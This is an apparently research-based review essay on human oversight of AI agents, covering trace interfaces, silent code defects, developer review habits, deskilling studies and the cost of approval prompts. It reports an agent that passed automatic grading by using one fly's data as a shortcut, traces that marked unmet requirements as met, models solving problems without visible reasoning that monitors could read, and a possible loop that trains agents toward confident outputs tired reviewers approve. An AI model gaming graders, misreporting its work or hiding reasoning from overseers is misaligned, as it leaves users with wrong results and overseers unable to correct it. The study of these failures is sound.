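The final interface combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unclear, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and highlighted the relevant part of a screenshot.

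Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the standard Magentic-UI trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could use the web freely.

| | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Average time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
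| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when people missed a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

Hedges' *g* is the measure Vaccaro and colleagues used to pool experiments. People who caught a wrong answer did so 41 seconds faster with the new interface. Dividing this by the typical variation in their times, about 62 seconds around the average, gives 0.66. The correction for small samples lowers this to about 0.65, and the minus sign means less time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

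These values of *g* are large but very uncertain, because the study had only 12 people. The 95% confidence interval for −0.65 runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the new interface may not have saved any time. The interval for 0.85 runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which only just excludes no effect. The 22 missed errors also came from at most 12 people, so they are not 22 independent pieces of evidence.

The published averages also imply that, with each interface, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers they judged and accepted the other 11, an overreliance rate of 46%. Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface only because people rejected no right answers, compared with two with the standard trace. But people who missed an error were more confident with the new interface.

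A product team that measured speed and confidence would probably count this redesign as a success. The ticks may explain some of the confidence. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if it wasn't, much as the summary flags in the spreadsheets could show "OK" over a broken test. One participant said of the tick, "it just seems like it's 100% confident". People also tended to check the easy things, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

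The study may understate how much the design could help. Because people could browse the web, many did the task themselves, which would have reduced any difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday use. But the researchers also prepared every highlight and assumption by hand, and software that had to find them would make mistakes.

### A refund that disappeared

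To check a browsing agent's trace, the user would have to revisit the pages it describes. Code should be easier to check, because the finished work is on the screen and anyone can run it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested how well 36 people with at least basic Python skills checked an agent's programs. The team again included Pattie Maes, who thought in 1997 that people only needed to judge whether a delegated job had been done to their satisfaction.

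Each participant completed six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of them. In another two, it had an obvious fault that made the supplied tests fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, so the code passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. Participants were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

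One task was to add up what each member of a club owed. The program had to count approved charges, ignore cancelled ones and subtract refunds. The planted defect made it ignore refunds too. With some invented amounts, the tests a participant might try would come out like this:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the defective code |
|---|---|---|
| $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
| $50 charge and a cancelled $30 charge | $50 | $50 |
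| $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

Testing a simple charge shows nothing wrong, and neither does testing a cancellation, though that is a sensible test. Only testing a refund exposes the defect. The participant then has to realise that $50 is the wrong total, correct the code and test it again. Someone who reads the code closely can also find the mistake without testing.

Nine of the 12 people who got this defect fixed it, but only one in 12 fixed a defect in a program that merged overlapping class bookings. The code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so it merged a class ending at ten o'clock with one starting at ten. To notice this, people had to think of testing back-to-back classes.

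Overall, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most of these programs would have met Maes's standard, because the people who had delegated the work were satisfied with it.

### Checks that could not find the error

Most of the misses came after people had done some checking of their own. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did more than run the required tests. In 23 tasks, the extra checks were general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40, people tested something specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. Five times they didn't see what that evidence meant, and four times they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

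Participants who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, against 5.8 for those who didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Products that measure oversight by counting clicks may therefore record the most useful checking as inactivity.

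Programming skill helped people fix the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so frequent use doesn't seem to teach people how to check agents' work.

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom recalled that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". The experiment gave some support to the idea that a visible failure makes people more alert. People fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came straight after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. One success by the agent may have been enough to make them relax.

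That second figure comes from six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. The paper's totals also don't quite agree. It reports elsewhere that people fixed 40% of the silent defects that came after a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35, but these two groups add up to 13. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%. Seeing a visible failure earlier made no overall difference, since people fixed 40% of the silent defects that came after one and 39% of those that came before.

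Feedback may have helped participants more. After three tasks, they saw their results, including defects they had missed. In later tasks, they fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They were no more likely to make extra checks than before, but more of those checks led them to the defect. Practice could explain part of the improvement. Their confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

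The agent's code was faulty in four of every six tasks, which should have kept people more alert than a good agent would. But participants weren't working on their own software, and one admitted making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant.

### The shortcuts developers take

Professional developers face the same problem with much more code. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All 17 used agents at least weekly, and most were experienced programmers. They put effort into instructing agents and agreeing on plans with them, but they rarely followed a trace while an agent was running. Most gave their agents small jobs that finished quickly, so they could wait for the result.

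They then took shortcuts when reviewing it. Several treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. "I just look at the plan," one said, adding that what happened in between didn't matter. But an agent can carry out a good plan badly, and some people who used Magentic-UI accepted wrong answers because the steps looked logical.

Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that nobody would need to read code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the specification captured everything the product manager or designer wanted. This would shift the work of checking from reading code to writing tests. Every silent defect in the programming experiment passed the supplied tests, and finding one usually took an extra test that somebody had to think of.

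Skimming was common too. One developer looked over the names and inputs of new functions before submitting code and questioned any that seemed unnecessary. This can catch an unneeded function, but it won't catch an error inside a needed one, such as a mistaken "less than or equal to".

When the work went beyond their knowledge, developers tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed, which is reasonable as long as they don't both make the same mistake.

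Some developers were far stricter. One read and approved every line because colleagues made decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. This takes a lot of time, because an agent may change other parts of the program when it corrects one problem, so a careful reviewer has to read everything again after each correction. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as a necessary response to more output than anyone can read. Their interviews can't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. Agents now take on longer jobs than these developers were delegating, which makes reading everything even less realistic.

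### The right number from the wrong method

The errors so far have all been in the result, but Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory where work could be unacceptable even if the result was right. The laboratory was testing agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. One task used data on fruit flies that moved while a light went on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average those figures across all the flies.

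The agent's answer fell within the accepted range, so the automatic grading passed it. When the researchers checked the agent's method, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at about the average speed. With other flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer, and no one could have known from the output file.

The biologists compared the agent's steps with a rule, which was to calculate a figure for every fly before averaging, rather than asking whether the steps sounded sensible. That helps explain the apparent conflict with the Magentic-UI results, in which attention to the process led people to accept wrong answers. A flowchart box labelled "calculate average speeds" would have hidden the shortcut from the biologists too. A trace is most useful to people who know which step matters and can see exactly how the agent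 carried it out.

The laboratory also had a quick check that needed no trace. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't do this, something went wrong before the labelling started.

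Passi and Singh recommend that designers look for cues like this one, which an expert can read in time to act, instead of displaying everything the agent does. But even a good cue can miss errors. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The plot would still look right because the two lines would still alternate.

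From this fieldwork and earlier research, they set out four conditions for effective oversight:

- knowledge of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail
- observation of its actions, including assumptions and intermediate steps
- control over what it may do and how
- intervention early enough to prevent or correct harm

The last depends on the other three. A pause button is useless to someone who can't tell that the agent has gone wrong, and the analyst can't correct a valuation date she has no reason to doubt. Passi and Singh found that builders of the products they examined mostly provided ways to intervene, and sometimes to control the agent, but gave much less help with knowledge and observation. They suggest this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent did.

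The programming experiment fits this description. Participants had full control of the code and could change it at any time, but most of their failures came earlier, in knowing what to test and understanding the results. The argument for the four conditions rests on a few cases, mostly from one laboratory that reviewed agents after they had finished. Nobody has tested whether people catch more errors with products that meet all four. The developer interviews are not fully independent support, since Passi worked on both projects and, according to Data & Society (2026), the research institute that published the fieldwork, is a contracted researcher at Microsoft.

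### When the reasoning isn't written down

Many of these designs depend on agents writing out their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), these problems include mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes.

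So a short or empty reasoning panel doesn't tell users that the task was simple or that the agent made no debatable choices. The programmers who stopped Claude when its reasoning showed that it had misunderstood them would have had nothing to react to if the panel had been empty. The specification design would have the same problem, because the researchers drew up its requirements and assumptions from the agent's own reasoning. Any assumption the agent never wrote down would be missing from the list, and users might find a short list reassuring.

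Interfaces can still record what an agent does, regardless of what it writes. On the Seattle Aquarium's website, the agent left the box for Washington residents unticked. Software could show the user that box and ask whether the family lives in the state. A programmer can likewise enter a $50 charge and a $50 refund and check that the total is zero, without knowing how the agent reasoned.

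## Does easy use weaken the user's own understanding over time?

A user who skims an agent's work may miss an error they know enough to catch. After years of delegating that work, they may lose the knowledge, and then even careful reading won't help. If the analyst has forgotten how NPV sets the valuation date because agents build all her workbooks, she needs practice. A trainee who has always had an agent may never have learned how the function does this.

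Most experiments on explanations, friction and traces measured the errors people missed in one session, but lost knowledge takes longer to appear. The best evidence so far concerns people failing to learn something new, which is much easier to test than experts forgetting what they know.

### Finishing the task without learning from it

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers write two short programs with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had a GPT-4o-based chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

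The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. (The paper gives the difference as 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is 15%.) The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which people have to do when they check an agent's program. People without AI had run into more errors during the task and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them more. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished both programs and four of the 26 people without AI did not.

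Participants without AI scored higher at every level of experience. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior. But participants were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as possible, so they had little reason to study the library.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three larger randomised experiments. Participants worked through a set of problems, and some people had GPT-5 in a sidebar that already had the answers. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. They could skip a problem without penalty.

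| Task | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI help / no AI | Skipped: after AI help / no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying answers. The second experiment excluded people based on a test they took before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in the second experiment could have been due to chance.

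People without AI had just practised on 11 similar problems, while most of the others had been getting answers from the chatbot. This difference in practice could help explain the gap between the groups, since fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't erase what people learned about fractions at school. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a problem to take, which makes working alone feel harder. They tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted until the next day.

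*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar trade-off among 55 students. Those who used AI scored higher on a coding assessment (0.89 against 0.69) and finished faster (16.4 minutes against 24.1), but retained less.

### Did experienced doctors lose skill?

The most prominent study of the loss of an established skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. They then used it on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

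In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

All four centres introduced the software within a few weeks of each other, so the study has no comparison group of doctors who worked without it during the same months. Anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational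 study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, thought the heavier workload might have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors with so much experience could lose real skill in three months.

The patients' median age also fell, from 62 to 59, and older people have many more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall in detection of about the same size, but they couldn't adjust for factors the centres didn't record. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study lacks data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find.

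Detection *with* the software was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% doctors achieved before they had it. That difference could be chance, but a heavier workload or different patients would explain it at least as well as lost skill. To determine whether the software weakens doctors' skill, researchers would have to give it to a random half of them and later test everyone without it.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss in a newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the doctors used similar software, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

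| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was gone, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. Experienced doctors may still have declined modestly, though probably not as much as those in Poland.

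Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using the software on other days. Someone used to waiting for a box to appear may search less actively when it doesn't, then recover the habit of searching once the software is permanently removed. That would be a danger in a clinic that uses the software only on some days, but it wouldn't be a loss of skill. One weakness of the Norwegian study is that the software never improved the experienced doctors' detection, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to rely on it.

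*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 study whose authors include Pattie Maes, drew more public attention than any of these. According to Zhou, it recorded the brain activity of people writing essays and found the least engagement among those using ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues list it among studies limited by small samples. Anyone who hands over part of a task would also be expected to show less brain activity, and this doesn't mean that they will write worse essays later.

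### What the interface adds to the effect

Shen and Tamkin compared AI help with no AI, so their results can't separate the effect of the help from the effect of how it was delivered. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, came closer by giving everyone the same model, GPT-4.1, in one of two forms. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. One group had an agent that edited their code directly, while the other had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic examples of up to five lines, which they had to adapt.

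The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but understood their own code much less well. They had a summary of each edit and could accept or reject it, but this evidently didn't make up for not writing the code themselves. They still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

Next, everyone had to add features to their own game using only the chatbot. The agent's users did slightly better, but they had started with better code. Once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that, the agent's users did worse.

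With the agent, the finished code also didn't show who understood it. Among students who used the chatbot, those who had scored higher on a web programming test beforehand produced more accurate code. Nearly everyone who used the agent produced accurate code, but the students who knew less beforehand still understood less of it. A manager who saw only the website couldn't tell which students could repair it.

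Some comprehension questions asked which pieces of code were in the student's program, and these favour students who typed the code themselves. The gap did not hold for questions about how the site would behave if a line changed, which are probably closest to what a reviewer needs to know. The two tools also gave different amounts of help, so the experiment compares two realistic products rather than two ways of displaying the same help.

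In the *Vibe-GUIDE* experiment, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) gave all 16 developers the same coding agent through a chat panel, and gave half of them a map of the project as well. The map shows up to about eight parts of the program, labelled by what they do, with arrows for how they affect each other. Parts blink while the agent works on them and stay highlighted after it changes them.

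Both groups completed every task and had similar overall comprehension scores. The group with the map showed a better grasp of how the parts related and trusted the agent less, but found the work more mentally demanding. With eight people in each group, this is weak evidence that an interface can preserve some understanding without making the agent do less.

### Does supervising an agent wear down the supervisor?

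The people in these experiments were mostly using AI to get a task done. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are concerned with people who must also supervise it. Their argument, published in August, extends Bainbridge's ironies to agents:

1. Agents can take costly or irreversible actions, and reviewing only the final output misses some of their errors. Somebody therefore has to supervise them while they work.
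2. Current design centres the agent. Developers measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and the agent presents its work on its own terms. The user has to pursue their own goal, follow a rapid stream of plans and actions, and judge each request for approval, with little support for doing all three.
3. This way of working wears down the skills it requires. People who mostly approve have fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives or do the underlying work. In the paper's words, "oversight degrades the overseer".
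4. The approvals may feed back into training. If developers treat an approval as a sign of success, they will train agents to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans. Those make the next careless approval more likely, even though no developer intended it.

The second step fits the evidence from current products, including earlier research by Passi that the paper cites. The third combines fatigue with loss of expertise, but a break can cure only the fatigue. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but that doesn't show what they would know a year later. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on lasting loss, and Liu and colleagues measured loss over minutes. A convincing test would spend months following people who supervise agents and people who do the same work by hand, then compare how many planted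 errors each group finds.

Mitchell and colleagues describe the fourth step as a potential loop and don't identify an agent that has gone through it. The loop is plausible, since they cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. But it depends on developers training models on raw approvals. Developers can discount careless approvals by comparing approvals with what went wrong, and the paper recommends such audits.

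Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that today's problems may be temporary because people will adapt, as they did when they learned when to trust search engines and autocomplete. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise in the middle of a long plan. They add that people already report losing focus and skill, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them.

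The reply shows that supervising an agent is harder than using a search engine, but not that people can't learn to do it. Whether they learn probably depends on whether they find out about their mistakes. Someone who opens an irrelevant search result notices immediately, but an analyst who approves a wrong valuation may never hear about it and can repeat the mistake for years. The programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied fixed more silent defects after seeing which ones they had missed. People can apparently adapt to agents, but ordinary use may not give them the feedback they need.

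### Ways of using AI that preserve learning

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group at work and sorted most of them by how they used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
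| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

Weighted by group size, the last three groups averaged 69% on the quiz and the first three averaged 33%. The last three also took slightly less time, about 23 minutes compared with 24. Only the people who delegated everything saved time, and they finished less than five minutes sooner than the people who scored highest.

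This is the most encouraging evidence that people can work quickly and still learn, but it comes from 24 people who chose their own approach. Curious or able programmers may ask more questions and would have learned more anyway. The same doubt applies to the second fractions experiment. People who said they had used the AI for hints or clarification later solved 76% of the problems alone, almost the same as people without AI (77%) and well above those who had mainly asked for answers (65%).

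A designer can make the better approach the default. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which practising maths with GPT-4 lowered high-school students' later unaided results, while a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 54 learners were split into three groups. One group had an ordinary assistant, a second had an AI tutor that wouldn't give complete solutions, and a third had the same kind of tutor plus a workbench for writing, running and debugging code. The third group learned the most, regardless of prior knowledge. Since both tutors withheld complete solutions, the workbench itself seems to have helped, plausibly because learners could try an idea and see it fail. The trial tested learning, so it doesn't show whether a workplace tool with these limits would be fast enough for people to keep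 using it.

People's preferences depend on their goals. In *Towards SocratiCode* (2026), a small study, school-age learners who helped design a programming tutor preferred hints and several attempts to immediate solutions. Balepur's students, who had a website to finish, preferred the agent. An office worker with a deadline is more like Balepur's students, and may switch off a tutor that withholds the answer.

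Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose that workplaces protect employees' skills outside the main task. Employees would regularly do some of the work without AI, as Bainbridge proposed for plant operators, or would rotate between assisted and unassisted versions. The analyst might build one valuation in ten herself. This takes time, and the paper doesn't establish how much practice would be enough.

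The paper also suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and giving people a break or retraining when they miss them. Planted errors could give people feedback they don't get in ordinary use, if the employer tells them what they missed. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could also use the results to judge performance. Employees might then learn to spot the planted errors instead of the real ones.

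## When should an interface be easy, and when should it slow the user down?

Approval prompts, forced pauses and regular practice without AI all take time, and in the experiments some of them prevented few or no errors. A product that used all of them at every step would be too slow for most people. Designers therefore have to work out which steps are worth slowing down.

### When a system should act without asking

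Two years after Shneiderman and Maes debated software agents, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed a rule for when an agent should act by itself. Its example was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then open the calendar and fill in a draft appointment.

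Horvitz gives each of four outcomes a utility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the outcome is for the user. In his notation, A is the action, G is the goal it serves, and ¬ means "not". The values below are invented.

| | User wants the calendar | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut opens it | u(A,G) = 1.0 | u(A,¬G) = 0.8 |
| LookOut does nothing | u(¬A,G) = 0.4 | u(¬A,¬G) = 1.0 |

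Write *q* for the probability that the user wants the action. The expected utility of each choice is then:

- acting = *q* × u(A,G) + (1 − *q*) × u(A,¬G)
- not acting = *q* × u(¬A,G) + (1 − *q*) × u(¬A,¬G)

The cost of acting wrongly, *W*, is u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G), which is 0.2 here. The cost of failing to act, *F*, is u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), which is 0.6. Acting is better when *q* × *F* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *W*, and rearranging this gives the rule:

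act without asking when *q* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *F*)

LookOut should therefore open the calendar when the probability is above 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 25%.

The threshold changes with the situation. Someone concentrating on other work would mind an unwanted calendar more. If that lowered u(A,¬G) from 0.8 to 0.4, *W* would be 0.6 and the threshold 50%. For destructive actions, the threshold is close to 100%. Suppose an agent isn't sure whether its user wants it to delete some files. Deleting them wrongly lowers utility by the full 1.0, while failing to delete them when the user wanted it lowers utility by only 0.01, because the user can delete them later in a few seconds. The agent should delete the files only if it is more than 99% sure the user wants it to.

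The system can also ask, and Horvitz gives this option two utilities, depending on whether the user wants the calendar. Suppose a question to the person who is concentrating is worth 0.9 if they want it, because the question delays them slightly, and 0.95 if they don't, because the question is a smaller nuisance than the calendar. The expected utility of asking is *q* × 0.9 + (1 − *q*) × 0.95. Given the utilities of the other two options, LookOut should do nothing when *q* is below about 9%, ask when it is between 9% and 85%, and act when it is higher.

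When LookOut couldn't find a day and time in a message, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user, instead of asking a question. Horvitz recommends doing less whenever a system is uncertain, because a small correct step saves the user from having to undo a larger wrong one. He describes the program and a small study of when to offer help, but he did not test whether people made fewer scheduling mistakes with it.

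The rule works only if the estimate of *q* is sound. When Anthropic's automated check missed dangerous actions in the March tests, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed. A system that overestimates *q* in this way will go ahead without asking the user when it most needs to ask.

Also, the rule only covers whether the user wants the action, not whether the system will do it properly. The analyst wanted a valuation, but not one for the wrong date.

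### When a question is worth the interruption

A similar calculation can cover mistakes in the work. Let *p* be the chance that an action is a mistake and *L* the loss if the mistake goes through. Let *d* be the chance that the user catches the mistake when asked, and *c* the loss from asking, mostly the user's time.

- without a question, expected loss = *p* × *L*
- with a question, expected loss plus the cost of asking = *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* + *c*

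The question lowers the expected loss by *p* × *d* × *L*, so it is worth asking when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose one action in 1,000 would do $10,000 of damage, and asking the user to approve an action costs 50 cents, which is 30 seconds of their time at $60 an hour. Early in a session, Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands. At that rate, each prompt prevents an average of 0.001 × 0.17 × $10,000 = $1.70 of damage, a net gain of $1.20. After 50 or more prompts, the testers stopped only about 5%, so each prompt prevents an average of 50 cents of damage, which equals its cost.

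### Why more questions can protect less

To simplify, suppose users catch 17% of mistakes during the first 50 questions and 5% after that. If an agent asks about 100 equally risky actions, the first 50 questions bring a net gain of $60 and the other 50 break even. If the detection rate fell below 5%, each further question would cost more than it saved.

Some actions are much riskier than others, though. Suppose that 10 of the 100 actions, spread evenly through the session, each have a 0.91% chance of being a mistake, while the other 90 each have a 0.01% chance. The average is still one in 1,000.

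| | Ask about all 100 | Ask about the 10 riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from these actions | $1,000 | $910 |
| Average chance of catching a mistake | 11% | 17% |
| Damage prevented | $110 | $155 |
| Cost of asking | $50 | $5 |
| Net gain | $60 | $150 |

The 10 questions prevent more damage than the 100 because the routine ones use up the attention people need for the risky ones. Even when the user is fresh, a routine question costs 50 cents and prevents only 17 cents of damage.

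This assumes that people stay alert if they get fewer questions, which nobody has shown for agents. Yan found no benefit from asking fewer questions, but the experiment may have been too short to tire anyone.

An automated check makes routine questions worth even less. In Anthropic's trial, the check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those 116. If users catch that few of the commands the check misses, a question about a command with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10,000 in damage prevents about six cents of damage on average. The possible damage would have to be about $88,000 for the question to be worth 50 cents. Users may catch many more mistakes that depend on something only they know, such as which files they meant.

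### What the calculation leaves out

Users sometimes refuse harmless actions. If they refuse 1% of them and each refusal wastes $20 of work, each question costs another 20 cents on average, so the question that broke even at a 5% detection rate would lose money.

The formula also treats each mistake as separate, but an agent that misreads a request may get every later step wrong. One early question about the plan could prevent all of those errors, provided the plan makes the misunderstanding visible. Asking about each later step would show the user only a small piece of the same problem each time.

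Averages also obscure the risk of disaster. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing $10,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million both have an expected loss of $10. A small company could survive the first loss but perhaps not the second, so it would be sensible to pay more than the formula suggests to avoid the larger loss.

Questions also break the user's concentration, which may do more harm than the seconds spent answering, but they may keep the user familiar with the work. Designers rarely know *p* or *d*. The detection rate depends on what the question shows as much as on who answers it, so a company that rewrites a question has to measure the rate again.

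### Six ways to catch or limit mistakes

Designers can do much more than add questions. Some designs help people notice a mistake, while others make it cheaper.

| Design | What it costs | What it can reveal | Evidence on catching errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | Engineering and storage, with almost no effort from the user | Nothing, because somebody has to notice the mistake | Little direct evidence |
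| Review by stakes and reversibility | A few questions, and missed errors where the system misjudges the stakes | Mistakes in the actions it selects | One small test of fewer questions found no gain |
| Detail on request | Effort from people who look | Anything in the record, but only to people who open it | Mixed, and most people offered sources never opened one |
| Stated assumptions | Reading time | Choices the agent made for the user, if it recorded them | Mixed results from small studies |
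| Planted test errors | Staff time, and care to remove them afterwards | How many mistakes reviewers miss | Useful for measurement, with weaker evidence that they train people |
| Adaptive friction | Monitoring of the user, and interruptions at the wrong moment | Signs that the user may be accepting something carelessly | Researchers have tested warnings at risky moments, but little that adjusts to the user's behaviour |

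Undo lowers the loss from a mistake. In the example, each action carried an expected loss of $10. Suppose users notice 60% of mistakes in time without prompting, and reversing one costs $50. The expected loss falls to 0.001 × (0.6 × $50 + 0.4 × $10,000) = $4.03. A question would have to catch about 60% of mistakes to save as much, and it would interrupt the user every time. But undo gives little protection against hidden mistakes. The analyst could restore an earlier workbook if she knew the date was wrong, but she couldn't take back a price her company had already agreed to.

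For the same reason, stakes and reversibility should be considered together. The formula can set a threshold for review. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of a mistake and a 17% detection rate, a 50-cent question is worth asking when the unrecoverable loss would exceed about $2,900. At a 5% detection rate, the threshold rises to $10,000. Judging the stakes is the hard part. Deleting a file is trivial if the user has a copy and serious if they don't, and a fixed list of dangerous commands doesn't account for that.

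Another option is to have people review only the cases where the system is unsure. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of answers that will contain the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system uses it, and if it has several, a person chooses. Research cited in the paper found that, on certain tasks, people and the system together were more accurate when people could choose only from that set. The method suits problems with a fixed list of possible answers, such as a diagnosis, better than a workbook full of formulas. It also leaves single-answer sets unreviewed, even though they can be wrong.

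Keeping details behind a click saves space for people who don't want them, but it leaves users to decide when to look. Listing the AI's assumptions gives users more of a prompt to check, but in the last of the Magentic-UI studies, such a list did not help people catch more errors. A list seems most useful when readers can check each assumption, such as whether the family lives in Washington State, and when the list doesn't look like proof that everything else is right.

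Of these designs, only planted errors measure the detection rate directly. They may also teach people. Sterz and colleagues cite process-control research to support exposing people to system errors in training before they supervise the real system. The programmers in Dissanayake's experiment fixed more defects after seeing which ones they had missed, but the experiment had no comparison group without this feedback. Planted errors must also be harmless. Anthropic's planted commands never ran, but a company that planted a mistake in a valuation would need a reliable way to remove it.

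LookOut was modestly adaptive. Horvitz found that people spent longer on longer messages before they wanted help, so the program waited longer to offer it. An agent could similarly require more from someone who had approved 40 commands in a minute and less from someone who had opened each file. But this could easily slow down an expert who approves commands quickly because they know them well. Sterz and colleagues mention the simpler option of letting reviewers slow down a system's output.

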